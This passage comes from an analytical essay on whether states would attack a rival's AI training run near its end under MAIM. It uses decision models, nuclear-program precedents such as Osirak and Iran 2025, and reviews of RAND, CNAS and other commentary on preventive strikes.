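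Leaders could also save the time they would spend deliberating by letting a military commander or a cyber unit attack as soon as agreed signs appear. But the decision would then depend on the signs alone. If a project that shows them has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, about two in three such attacks would hit harmless projects, and nobody would have asked whether the diplomats were close to a deal. Governments might find this more tempting for covert sabotage than for missiles, because they could hope that the victim would blame a fault in its own systems.

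A government can also prepare the strike itself early. If its hackers already had access to the rival's network, it could act within hours, but the rival might find the intrusion and expect an attack.

### Minutes for missiles, weeks for models

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. After officers have detected and assessed a launch, a president might have fewer than ten minutes to decide. Governments therefore prepare nearly everything beforehand. Crews watch the sensors around the clock, planners have already written the options, and in the United States the president alone can give the order. False alarms still happen. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and a faulty chip caused similar alarms in June 1980.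 Officers recognized both as false within minutes because radars and satellites showed no incoming missiles.

Leaders would probably have weeks to judge a rival's training run, longer than they would have after a missile warning, but the question is harder. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while another month of satellite images cannot show what a model is for or what it will be able to do. A source inside the project might know, but an intelligence service can take months or years to recruit one. Even the developers may be unsure, as Anthropic's researchers were about the evidence that METR examined.

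A false missile warning becomes obvious within half an hour because nothing lands. A president can choose to wait, since missile submarines at sea would survive an attack and could still retaliate. But a government that lets a suspicious training run finish may learn nothing for months, because the developer can keep the model secret. If the government believes the finished model would be decisive, it also has no comparable way to retaliate afterward.

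Having weeks to decide is still an advantage, because it leaves time to get a second opinion, ask the rival what it is doing, or notice that two reports came from the same informant. A government could also give itself much longer by starting its assessment when builders clear the land, a year or more before the site is ready, instead of when training starts. That would work best for a new site built for one project, and would help much less if the rival trained on chips it had used for the previous year to answer customers' questions.

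## Why exposed sites restrain less near the end of a dash

Premise 5 is that exposure, which should keep both sides cautious, becomes a reason to attack near the end of a dash. Under MAIM, exposed sites are supposed to restrain a racer until it gives up. Whether they do depends partly on how much work remains, because a threat to wreck a project deters a government that has just started it more than one that will finish next week.

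### The case for leaving sites exposed

If each side can wreck the other's project, a government that starts a dash should expect to spend heavily and get no model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume its competitors will sabotage the project before it nears completion. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden their sites in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

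A government can also reassure its rivals by leaving its data centers open to attack, so that they could stop it if it tried to dominate them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that this works only if the rivals believe they could do enough damage. He doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry that vulnerable, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies.

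Mutual restraint requires both sides to have something to lose. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. It might accept the loss of its own weaker project to destroy the leader's. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Their own exposed data centers would give them little reason for caution.

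### Why the threat weakens as the run goes on

Consider a 60-day run that costs the racer 0.5 a day and would produce a model worth 100 to it. A strike before completion would deny it the model and destroy a site worth 30. If S is the racer's chance of finishing before an attack, then with n days left, carrying on is worth about

S × 100 − (1 − S) × 30 − 0.5n

and stopping is worth zero. If the rival has a 2 percent chance of attacking on any given day, S is 30 percent at the start. Carrying on is then worth −21, so the racer should not begin. With 30 days left, S is 55 percent and carrying on is worth 26.

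| Days left | Chance of finishing if the daily risk of attack is 2% | Daily risk of attack that would make the racer stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 55% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 12% |
| 3 | 94% | 38% |

A racer might get halfway because its rival was slow to notice, or because the run began as an ordinary commercial project. It would then have good reason to sprint to the end, even at a risk of attack that should have kept it from starting. To stop it with three days left, the rival would need to be about 30 times as likely to attack each day as at the beginning. To become that likely to attack, the rival has to put forces in place and accept weaker evidence, since stronger words aren't enough. This leads to the hair trigger that Mazarr warned about.

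Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that halts its program loses it, just as it would in an attack. This objection grows stronger as a dash goes on, because stopping at the start saves most of the money, while stopping in the last days saves little except the site.

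The rival can foresee the sprint. Suppose both sides know that a run will end on day 90, and the rival plans to strike on day 89. The racer expects this and moves its files and remaining work elsewhere on day 88. The rival expects that and plans to strike on day 87, so the racer moves on day 86. Taken literally, this reasoning moves the attack back to the first day.

The reasoning stops before it reaches the first days of the run, because a checkpoint from then is too weak for the racer to bother saving or for the rival to fear. The rival also won't attack until it is confident enough that the project is dangerous, which meant more than 50 percent in the strike-or-wait example. If its confidence passes that point on day 60, the strike could move from day 89 to day 60 but no earlier. The rival would then be acting on evidence that barely justifies an attack, and would give up whatever it could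 have learned in the next 29 days. Real governments probably wouldn't reason this far. In laboratory games with a similar structure, people usually cooperate for a good while before anyone defects.

### Threatening the project and threatening everything else

Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its plan will fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, so that the state would be worse off even if its plan succeeded. MIRI applies this distinction to MAIM, treating sabotage of a training run as denial and the attacks on non-AI assets at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder as punishment.

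MIRI doubts that denial can do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A state that expects to win permanent dominance may not be deterred by a delay, so MIRI thinks the threat would have to rely more on punishment, which would raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

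After the last useful moment to strike, the rival can no longer threaten denial, except by threatening the chips that run the finished model. It can still threaten punishment, because the racer's ports, power stations and military bases remain after the racer copies the weights. But the racer may not believe the threat, because once the model exists, carrying it out means starting a war that no longer prevents anything. Mazarr argues that the model might also protect its owner from the attack.

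Expecting the finished model to block some of the damage can change the racer's choice. If the racer would lose 300 from a punishment and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival will carry it out, its expected loss is 120, more than the model's value of 100. If it also thinks the finished model would block half of the damage, the expected loss falls to 60, and finishing looks worthwhile.

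Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the best reason to think that the threat of punishment would still work after the run ends. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States has failed to make it give them up. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. He expects this to remain true when one side has AGI.

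His argument is stronger for some threats than for others. A government facing conquest can believably threaten nuclear war because it has little left to lose. The same threat is hard to believe when the provocation is an AI company completing a training run. The threat of punishment could therefore restrain what the racer does with the finished model, but it would probably not have kept the racer from finishing it.

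If the rival agrees with Fearon, it can let the run finish and rely on its nuclear weapons afterwards. If it thinks the model will neutralize those weapons, it can't count on punishing the racer later and has to act now. So the threat of punishment lasts longest in the cases where the rival has least reason to strike. Delaney describes a middle ground by separating a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly get what it wanted, but might still lose cities to a few surviving warheads. With an overwhelming advantage, it would suffer almost no losses. A rival that expects the racer to gain only a decisive advantage keeps some power to punish it.

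### What the racer does when it expects an attack

A racer that expects an attack can protect its project in several ways, and most of them leave the rival less time.

The developer's easiest precaution is to send checkpoints off site early, which means a strike has to come sooner to be useful. A potential attacker probably can't see the copying, so it has to guess when the first dangerous copy will leave and strike before then.

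Dispersal lowers the chance that an attack will succeed. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one site, and three separate sites could each finish the work, it has only a 51 percent chance of destroying all three. With ten sites the chance is 11 percent. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Preparing new sites takes time, however, and a rival that sees the work has reason to attack before the racer can use them. (Hardening and dispersal can also be a long-term policy, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose. "Ways to relieve the pressure" discusses this.)

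While a training run stays secret, the rival loses time to respond without knowing there is a deadline. In the earlier example, a government that noticed the run on day 40 had 19 days to assess it and order a strike. If the racer hides the run for ten more days, the government has only nine.

The racer can also finish sooner by taking chips away from customers or other projects. With 50 percent more chips, 30 days of remaining work would take 20. If the risk of attack is 2 percent a day, the chance of an attack before the racer finishes would fall from 45 percent to 33 percent. The racer could save more time by cutting safety tests, but a rival that feared loss of control would then have more reason to fear the model.

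Finally, the racer can put its air defenses, cyber units and nuclear forces on alert. Once the alert is complete, it should restrain the rival by making an attack less likely to succeed and more dangerous to attempt. Until then, it encourages the rival to strike sooner. In the strike-or-wait example, defenses that cut the chance of a successful strike from 60 to 40 percent would raise the certainty needed for an attack from 50 to 75 percent. A government that was 60 percent sure would therefore attack before the defenses were ready but not afterwards. The rival might also take the alert for the start of an attack, because many of the same forces can be used for defense or attack. It could be right, since a state could protect its project by destroying the rival's weapons first, as Mueller notes.

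The rival's preparations can set off all these responses. The racer may start copying and dispersing as soon as it sees the rival move bombers or finds the rival's malware. This is a problem for MAIM's ladder of gradual escalation, whose milder early steps are meant to give the racer a chance to back down. A mild cyberattack three weeks before the end of a run also gives the racer three weeks to protect itself. A government that discovers a dash late therefore has reason to skip the milder steps and hide its preparations. If it does, the racer never gets the warning that might have stopped it.

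### When both sides are racing

If both sides have projects, each must also worry that the other will strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two rational governments fought a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

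In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent for both, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. At 80 percent, peace is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. Mutual fear adds nothing to the original danger below a limit of 50 percent, but makes attack certain above it. If only one side is over the limit, the other expects to have to fight, and war still results.

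Schelling's general limit is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. His model fixes the value of peace at 1, but in an AI race peace becomes less valuable to the side that expects to lose. If peace is worth v to that side, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1 − h/v. When h is 0.5, the limit falls from 50 percent at v = 1 to about 17 percent at v = 0.6 and zero at v = 0.5.

Suppose each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake. At the start of the race, this risk is not enough to make either side attack. Once the trailing side's value of peace falls to 0.6, it prefers to attack, though neither side has become more likely to attack by mistake. The leader still values peace at 1, but it can predict the trailing side's attack, so it attacks as well. The leader's strike would be preemptive, although the trailing side's motive was preventive.

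A finished model would also leave only the trailing side exposed, because the leader would have safe copies of its weights and could still destroy its rival's unfinished run. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its lead. If the trailing side expects this, it will value peace even less.

In Schelling's first model, fear either has no effect or makes war certain. He found a more gradual spiral when he added warning systems that could miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will respond to weaker evidence, so it is more likely to attack on a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. An AI project would give its owner many chances to make this kind of mistake. Ordinary faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run several times a day, and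 any such fault during a dash might look like sabotage.

Schelling also showed that a state can gain by making its own surprise attacks less effective, even if it must pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to a business partner who buys the other partner a padlock for their shared vault. By contrast, an easily destroyed site makes a surprise attack worth more. If peace is worth 1, raising h from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 70 to 50 percent. The vulnerability that should discourage a dash therefore also makes two racers quicker to attack each other.

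### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them. The victim's own weapons would very likely survive and get through. The weapons are hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks clear red lines, visibility, reliable attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure whether it has the other three features.

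Unlike the threat of nuclear retaliation, the threat to an unfinished model expires, and this is the most important difference near the end of a dash. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would strike. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination than launch a serious cyberattack, which might bring the nuclear response that American officials have hinted at. The racer can still threaten to retaliate after the run ends, when threats to its data center no longer restrain it. A site that is easy to destroy can therefore be fairly safe if its owner's nuclear forces make an attack too dangerous.

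Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it is a form of preemption. A state disrupts a project because it sees a threat, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike. For the same reason, the risk of sabotage can deter a racer even if nobody could trace the saboteur. They add that nuclear deterrence has held even when its assumptions were under strain, and that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify.

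Their broader reply is that building superintelligence, not MAIM, causes the tension. They see a bid for total dominance as coercive and a threat to sabotage it as self-defense.

They are right about the source of the fear, but their description of MAIM as preemption also explains why it is weak late in a dash. Unlike retaliation, preemption has to come before the act it is meant to prevent, so by their own account MAIM's main threat has a deadline.

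### When exposure still restrains a racer

Exposure still restrains a racer whose site is worth a lot apart from the model in training. If the site in the earlier example were worth 100 instead of 30, a daily risk of 6 percent, rather than 12 percent, would be enough to make the racer stop with ten days left. A company that earns most of its income from the same data center, or a country with only one such site, might be this cautious.

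Exposure can also restrain the racer until the last day if the racer keeps no copies elsewhere and the rival knows when the run will end and is clearly able and willing to strike. But a rival in this position also loses the most if it misses the deadline, as the earlier delay figures showed, so it has a strong reason to strike if the racer does not stop.

The racer must also believe that stopping will make it safe from attack, and this is harder to arrange late in a dash. A racer that pauses with ten days left still has a checkpoint and can finish in ten days whenever it likes. Stopping with 60 days left gives the rival much more protection, since a racer that secretly resumed would still need those 60 days. After a late pause, the rival would probably want the checkpoint deleted, which nobody can yet verify, or inspectors at the site for as long as the checkpoint exists. If the racer expects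 an attack even after stopping, it may as well continue.

Premise 5 is therefore strongest when the finished model is expected to be decisive and the racer is close to finishing it. If the model would bring only a modest advantage, the rival's armed forces could still punish its misuse, and neither side would have much reason to hurry.

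## Whether governments act on closing windows

A government can have good reasons to strike before a deadline and still let the deadline pass. No state is known to have attacked a data center to stop a training run, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programs, which rivals have threatened for decades and occasionally bombed. Like an AI project, a nuclear program uses a large fixed plant to make a small product that rivals fear. The United States had to decide whether to strike China's program in 1963–64. Israel faced the same decision over Iraq's program in 1981, and both countries faced it over Iran's in 2025.

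### China, 1963–64

American officials knew by the early 1960s that China was building an atomic bomb, and President Kennedy was alarmed enough to consider stopping it. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Planners in Washington considered air strikes, sabotage and raids from Taiwan.

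The deadline was China's first test, since after it the United States would be attacking a country with a working bomb. American intelligence misjudged the date. In late August 1964, analysts concluded from new satellite photographs that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, was a test site and could be ready in about two months. But they thought China would probably not have enough bomb material until after the end of the year. China tested its bomb on October 16. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where the analysts did not think production had started. They had expected China to use plutonium from a plant at Baotou, so a raid there would have hit the wrong plant.

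On September 15, a month before the test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test its bomb than attack without provocation, though they left open the possibility of acting if war broke out for some other reason. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that a strike might miss hidden sites and would at best delay the Chinese program. The officials did not know exactly when the test would happen, but they did not hurry to act because they had decided they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

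### Iraq, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid had to come before Iraq fueled the reactor, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that no Israeli government could have bombed it after that. The deadline therefore came from the greater harm a later strike could have caused, and it probably fell years before Iraq could have built a bomb.

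In 1981, Israel's government said that reliable sources expected Iraq's Osirak reactor to start at the beginning of either July or September. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election on June 30 and feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would not attack. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid, so better information did not settle the question. Begin was convinced of the danger, and the reactor's expected start and the election both gave him a reason not to wait.

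The evidence about Iraq's purpose was weaker than the evidence about the date. French technicians worked at the site, international inspectors visited it, and many specialists thought the reactor poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. After the raid, Iraq still had about 12 kilograms of highly enriched French fuel that it had not yet loaded. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq made plans to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb.

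### Iran, 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed the main ones, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, on June 22. Their main worry was uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short step from weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the attack began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

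Nobody could say firmly when Iran would have a nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that it could have one within a year or perhaps a few months, while American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and Israel attacked on what he counted as day 61. The opportunity to attack seems to have mattered more to Israel than any estimate of Iran's progress. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to deter an attack. Both might have recovered if Israel had waited.

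Iran's uranium survived the attacks on its enrichment plants. Satellite photographs from the days before the American strike showed a line of trucks at Fordow, though nobody has established what they carried. Ten cars could carry the whole stock in containers. After the strike, Iran cut back its cooperation with the inspectors, whose director, Rafael Grossi, thought much of the material was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The inspectors still had not verified this eight months later, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026.

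If inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium at Isfahan, they would at least know that none of it was anywhere else, but finding an AI model in one place would not rule out copies elsewhere.

How well the attacker knew the date does not explain these outcomes. Israel thought it knew the date in 1981, and that clearly hurried it. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked without knowing a date, and in 1964 the United States did not attack before a deadline that came sooner than it expected. Three cases prove little, but in a 2010 study of many more, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear program if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Hostility seems to come first, and the deadline then affects when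 a hostile government acts.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, asked in 2025 whether the race to AGI could lead to a preventive war. A later version of their working paper is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter he writes as a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which the study relies:

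- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The conflict a government expects might include excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war. The table applies the variables to the three nuclear cases, as the possible attacker saw them, and to an AI project in a nuclear-armed state.

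| Case | Expected shift in power | Would an attack work? | Cost of attacking | Is conflict inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Modest | Doubtful, because some sites were unknown | High | Not in most officials' view |
| Iraq, 1981 | Very large for Israel | Yes, against one unfinished reactor | Low | Yes, in Begin's view |
| Iran, 2025 | Very large for Israel | Partly, because of buried sites and portable uranium | Lower than in earlier years | Already under way |
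| AI project in a nuclear-armed state | Disputed | Perhaps a delay of weeks or months | Possibly nuclear war | Disputed |

The AI case looks most like China in 1964, except that some people expect AI to shift power far more. The RAND researchers think the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever builds it first. Such leaders might risk an attack if they thought they could avoid a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

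After working through three scenarios for preventive military action, the researchers judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They gave no number, and their finding does not rule out covert sabotage. Delaney's estimate of 25 percent, which also counts threats and sabotage, is therefore compatible with it. The finding is harder to reconcile with what Hendrycks and colleagues claim, that mutual sabotage already describes relations between the AI powers.

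Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The five premises describe an attack to prevent a monopoly, in which the state that is behind strikes before the leader finishes training. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger is greater after the leader finishes, when it can attack rivals that are still training.

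The strike-or-wait example shows how this could happen. In that example, a government had to be 50 percent sure that a project was dangerous before striking was better than never striking. Suppose the leader's finished model halves the cost of a strike to 15 and raises its chance of success from 60 to 80 percent. Suppose also that the leader would lose only 60 instead of 100, because losing a monopoly is not as bad as being dominated. It then needs to be only 15/(0.8 × 60), or about 31 percent, sure. If it would lose only 40, the threshold is still below 50 percent, at 47 percent. The leader would also have fewer doubts that such a model was dangerous, since it had built one.

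The premises about deadlines and weak intelligence still apply, because the leader would want to strike before its rival's run ended and would know little about when it would end. Exposure, however, now restrains only the rivals, and the leader faces a new deadline each time one of them nears the end of a run. A trailing state that expects this has more reason to attack first, which could somewhat raise the chance of the kind of strike that RAND considers less likely.

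The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some officers and public figures urged it to use them on the Soviet Union before the Soviets had their own, but no president did. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that misjudges the date this badly may lose its monopoly before it has decided whether to defend it.

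### Stokes's report and what he said about it

By 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a mainstream Washington think tank, was discussing strikes on Chinese data centers. Press accounts mixed what Jacob Stokes wrote in his August 27 report for the center with what he said at an online event a week later.

In the report, Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices Washington and Beijing face as each gets closer to it. China might achieve a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics, although the United States is months ahead. In that case, he thinks the American government should consider the feasibility of diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology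 site Developpez.com, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. He formally recommends the exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first.

At the event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to the way an earlier generation of officials learned how nuclear weapons worked and reasoned from the science to the policy.

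The headline on Wilkins's article turned all of this into a statement that it was time to consider military strikes. CNAS's own newsletter (CNAS, 2026) had described the report as a study of how the competition would play out and of the risks for both countries. The Shanghai news service Kankan went further than Wilkins, reporting in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (Kankan News, 2026) that the think tank had proposed military strikes, and presenting the nuclear comparison as Stokes's description of a preventive attack. Kankan's headline quoted a Chinese AI expert who attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety.

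In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, another Shanghai outlet, Guancha (2026), accused the think tank of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. The word "reckless" in the headline came from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had warned of a war between two nuclear powers. A longer text of the article on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, says that a think-tank report is not American policy but that it poisons the atmosphere. These were media commentaries, not statements by the Chinese government.

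The report is weak evidence that the United States would attack. American officials did much the same work on China in 1963–64, and it helped persuade them not to strike. But Chinese readers have now seen a former White House official discuss bombing their data centers, which may strengthen the belief that conflict is inevitable. If Chinese officials respond by hiding or protecting their AI projects, American analysts would have even less information about them.

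### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

None of the three countries in the nuclear cases had nuclear weapons when its rivals were deciding whether to attack. The United States and China both have them, and Rendall and colleagues see this as a strong reason to doubt that either would start a war over AI. They also doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, during fighting on its border with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and still had few weapons and limited means of delivering them, yet the Soviet Union did not attack.

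Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on a country's own territory, however. In May 2025 India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and the fighting ended after four days. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex also hit a nuclear-armed state. Pakistan and Russia could accept these losses without fearing for their survival. A government would find it much harder to accept losing a project that it thought would decide its future.

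Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a limited attack could still look rational. Their paper criticizes the case for an American race to superintelligence. They accept its assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this, but show that these assumptions make a race very dangerous. An American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia. Their governments might reason that Washington also wants to avoid a nuclear war and would probably not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. If the attack could destroy enough American infrastructure to remove the lead, they might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman call such attacks preemptive, although most would be preventive in the sense used here.

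The attackers could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. Their argument assumes that leaders see defeat as about as bad as nuclear war and that a limited attack would be enough. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons, which is a serious problem for their argument.

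Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about the race to advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players lose nothing when a simulated war goes badly. The game also assumed that radically transformative AI was possible, so it is better evidence of what people would do if they believed this than of whether leaders will come to believe it.

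Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, as a warning. They think leaders might do the same to avoid a rival's decisive advantage. The crisis also involved a closing window, because Kennedy's advisers debated bombing the missiles before they were ready to fire, and several pressed him to act quickly. He chose a naval blockade instead. By October 27 the CIA believed nearly all of the medium-range missile launchers were operational, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy ran a serious risk of war but let the deadline for a safer air strike pass, which left time for a deal. American intelligence had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know they had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

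Rendall and colleagues point out that a war over AI could also begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Such a war would probably have little to do with the end of a training run, because cutting off new chips would slow a rival's later models but not the current one, whose chips are already installed.

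### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

The main reason to expect restraint may be that leaders doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing to build it. Stokes similarly writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but may never be the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

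Some of this could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may only want American companies to make money, but a Chinese official who already feared American dominance could easily take the slogan more seriously. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

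Katzke and Futerman name three conditions, any one of which would allow a country to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have understood what superintelligence means, the country might keep its progress secret, or its rivals might think they could win and so prefer to keep racing. Katzke and Futerman find none of these reassuring. They think secrecy is unlikely to hold. If the rivals have not understood the stakes, they are not racing, and the country has no reason to race either. The last condition requires a close race that leaves no time for safety.

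Their objection to the first condition is too quick. American companies compete with one another for customers and investment, so they would build stronger models even if no Chinese leader believed in superintelligence. This condition may largely hold for now, which would explain why the pressure to strike has not yet produced an attack. They are only partly right about secrecy. Satellites would probably reveal a large project to China, but not how close it was to finishing, and the deadline is dangerous because China would know of the project without knowing its schedule.

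They also describe a dilemma about theft. China has less need to attack if it can keep up by stealing American research, so security that stops the theft makes military action more attractive. Strict security may also gather the work in one place, which a single attack could destroy. A company that protects its weights well could therefore make its data center a more likely target.

Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if there were clear evidence that a rival's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. Such evidence would remove leaders' main reason for doubt and make the expected shift in power look enormous. The public evidence so far, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, is probably not clear enough to convince a skeptical head of government. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots disagreed about the meaning of AGI even after they were given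 a scenario about it, which suggests that leaders would argue over clearer evidence too.

Clark sees an uncomfortable choice in the RAND study. Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare for it, but it also gives them the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely. Keeping quiet is risky too, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the complacency that makes war less likely can also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. Leaders who learn about AI's potential early at least have time to talk to their rivals before any training run is nearly finished.

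Leaders who are convinced late may have no good military option left. Suppose a government gets clear evidence of an intelligence explosion on day 70 of the run that could end on any day between day 80 and day 120. A strike that takes three weeks to prepare would be ready on day 91, when there is more than a one-in-four chance that the run is over. The government might decide it is too late, as the United States in effect did when it learned of the Soviet bomb in 1949. Or it might use whatever was ready, such as malware already inside the rival's network, with little time to check whether the evidence was right.

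## Ways to relieve the pressure

A rival's training run puts pressure on a government to strike if the government does not know when the run will end, expects to lose a great deal by acting too late, and believes an attack would work. Proposals to relieve the pressure try to change one of these conditions. Most would help more a year before a run ends than in its last month, so the hard test for a proposal is whether it would still help when the rival has 30 days left.

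Suppose the watching government faces the choice in the strike-or-wait example. It is 60 percent sure the project is dangerous. A strike would do 30 units of harm and have a 60 percent chance of success, and losing to a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. On these figures, the government slightly prefers attacking to never attacking. A strike takes three weeks to prepare, so the government has about eight days to decide.

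### Declaring runs and pausing them

The rival could remove the uncertainty about the date by announcing it. Daley describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and ban undeclared ones. Companies and cloud providers would keep records that would reveal any later change. A joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if they did not match. He considers this a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI can do, but a useful one, because both sides could keep developing AI.

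Suppose that without a declaration, the government's analysts think the run is equally likely to end on any of the next 60 days. If leaders take eight days to decide and the armed forces take 21 to prepare, the run has a 48 percent chance of ending before they can strike. A truthful declaration removes that risk but adds no time, so the government still has only eight days to decide. If the rival had declared a 90-day run before starting it, the government would have had 68.

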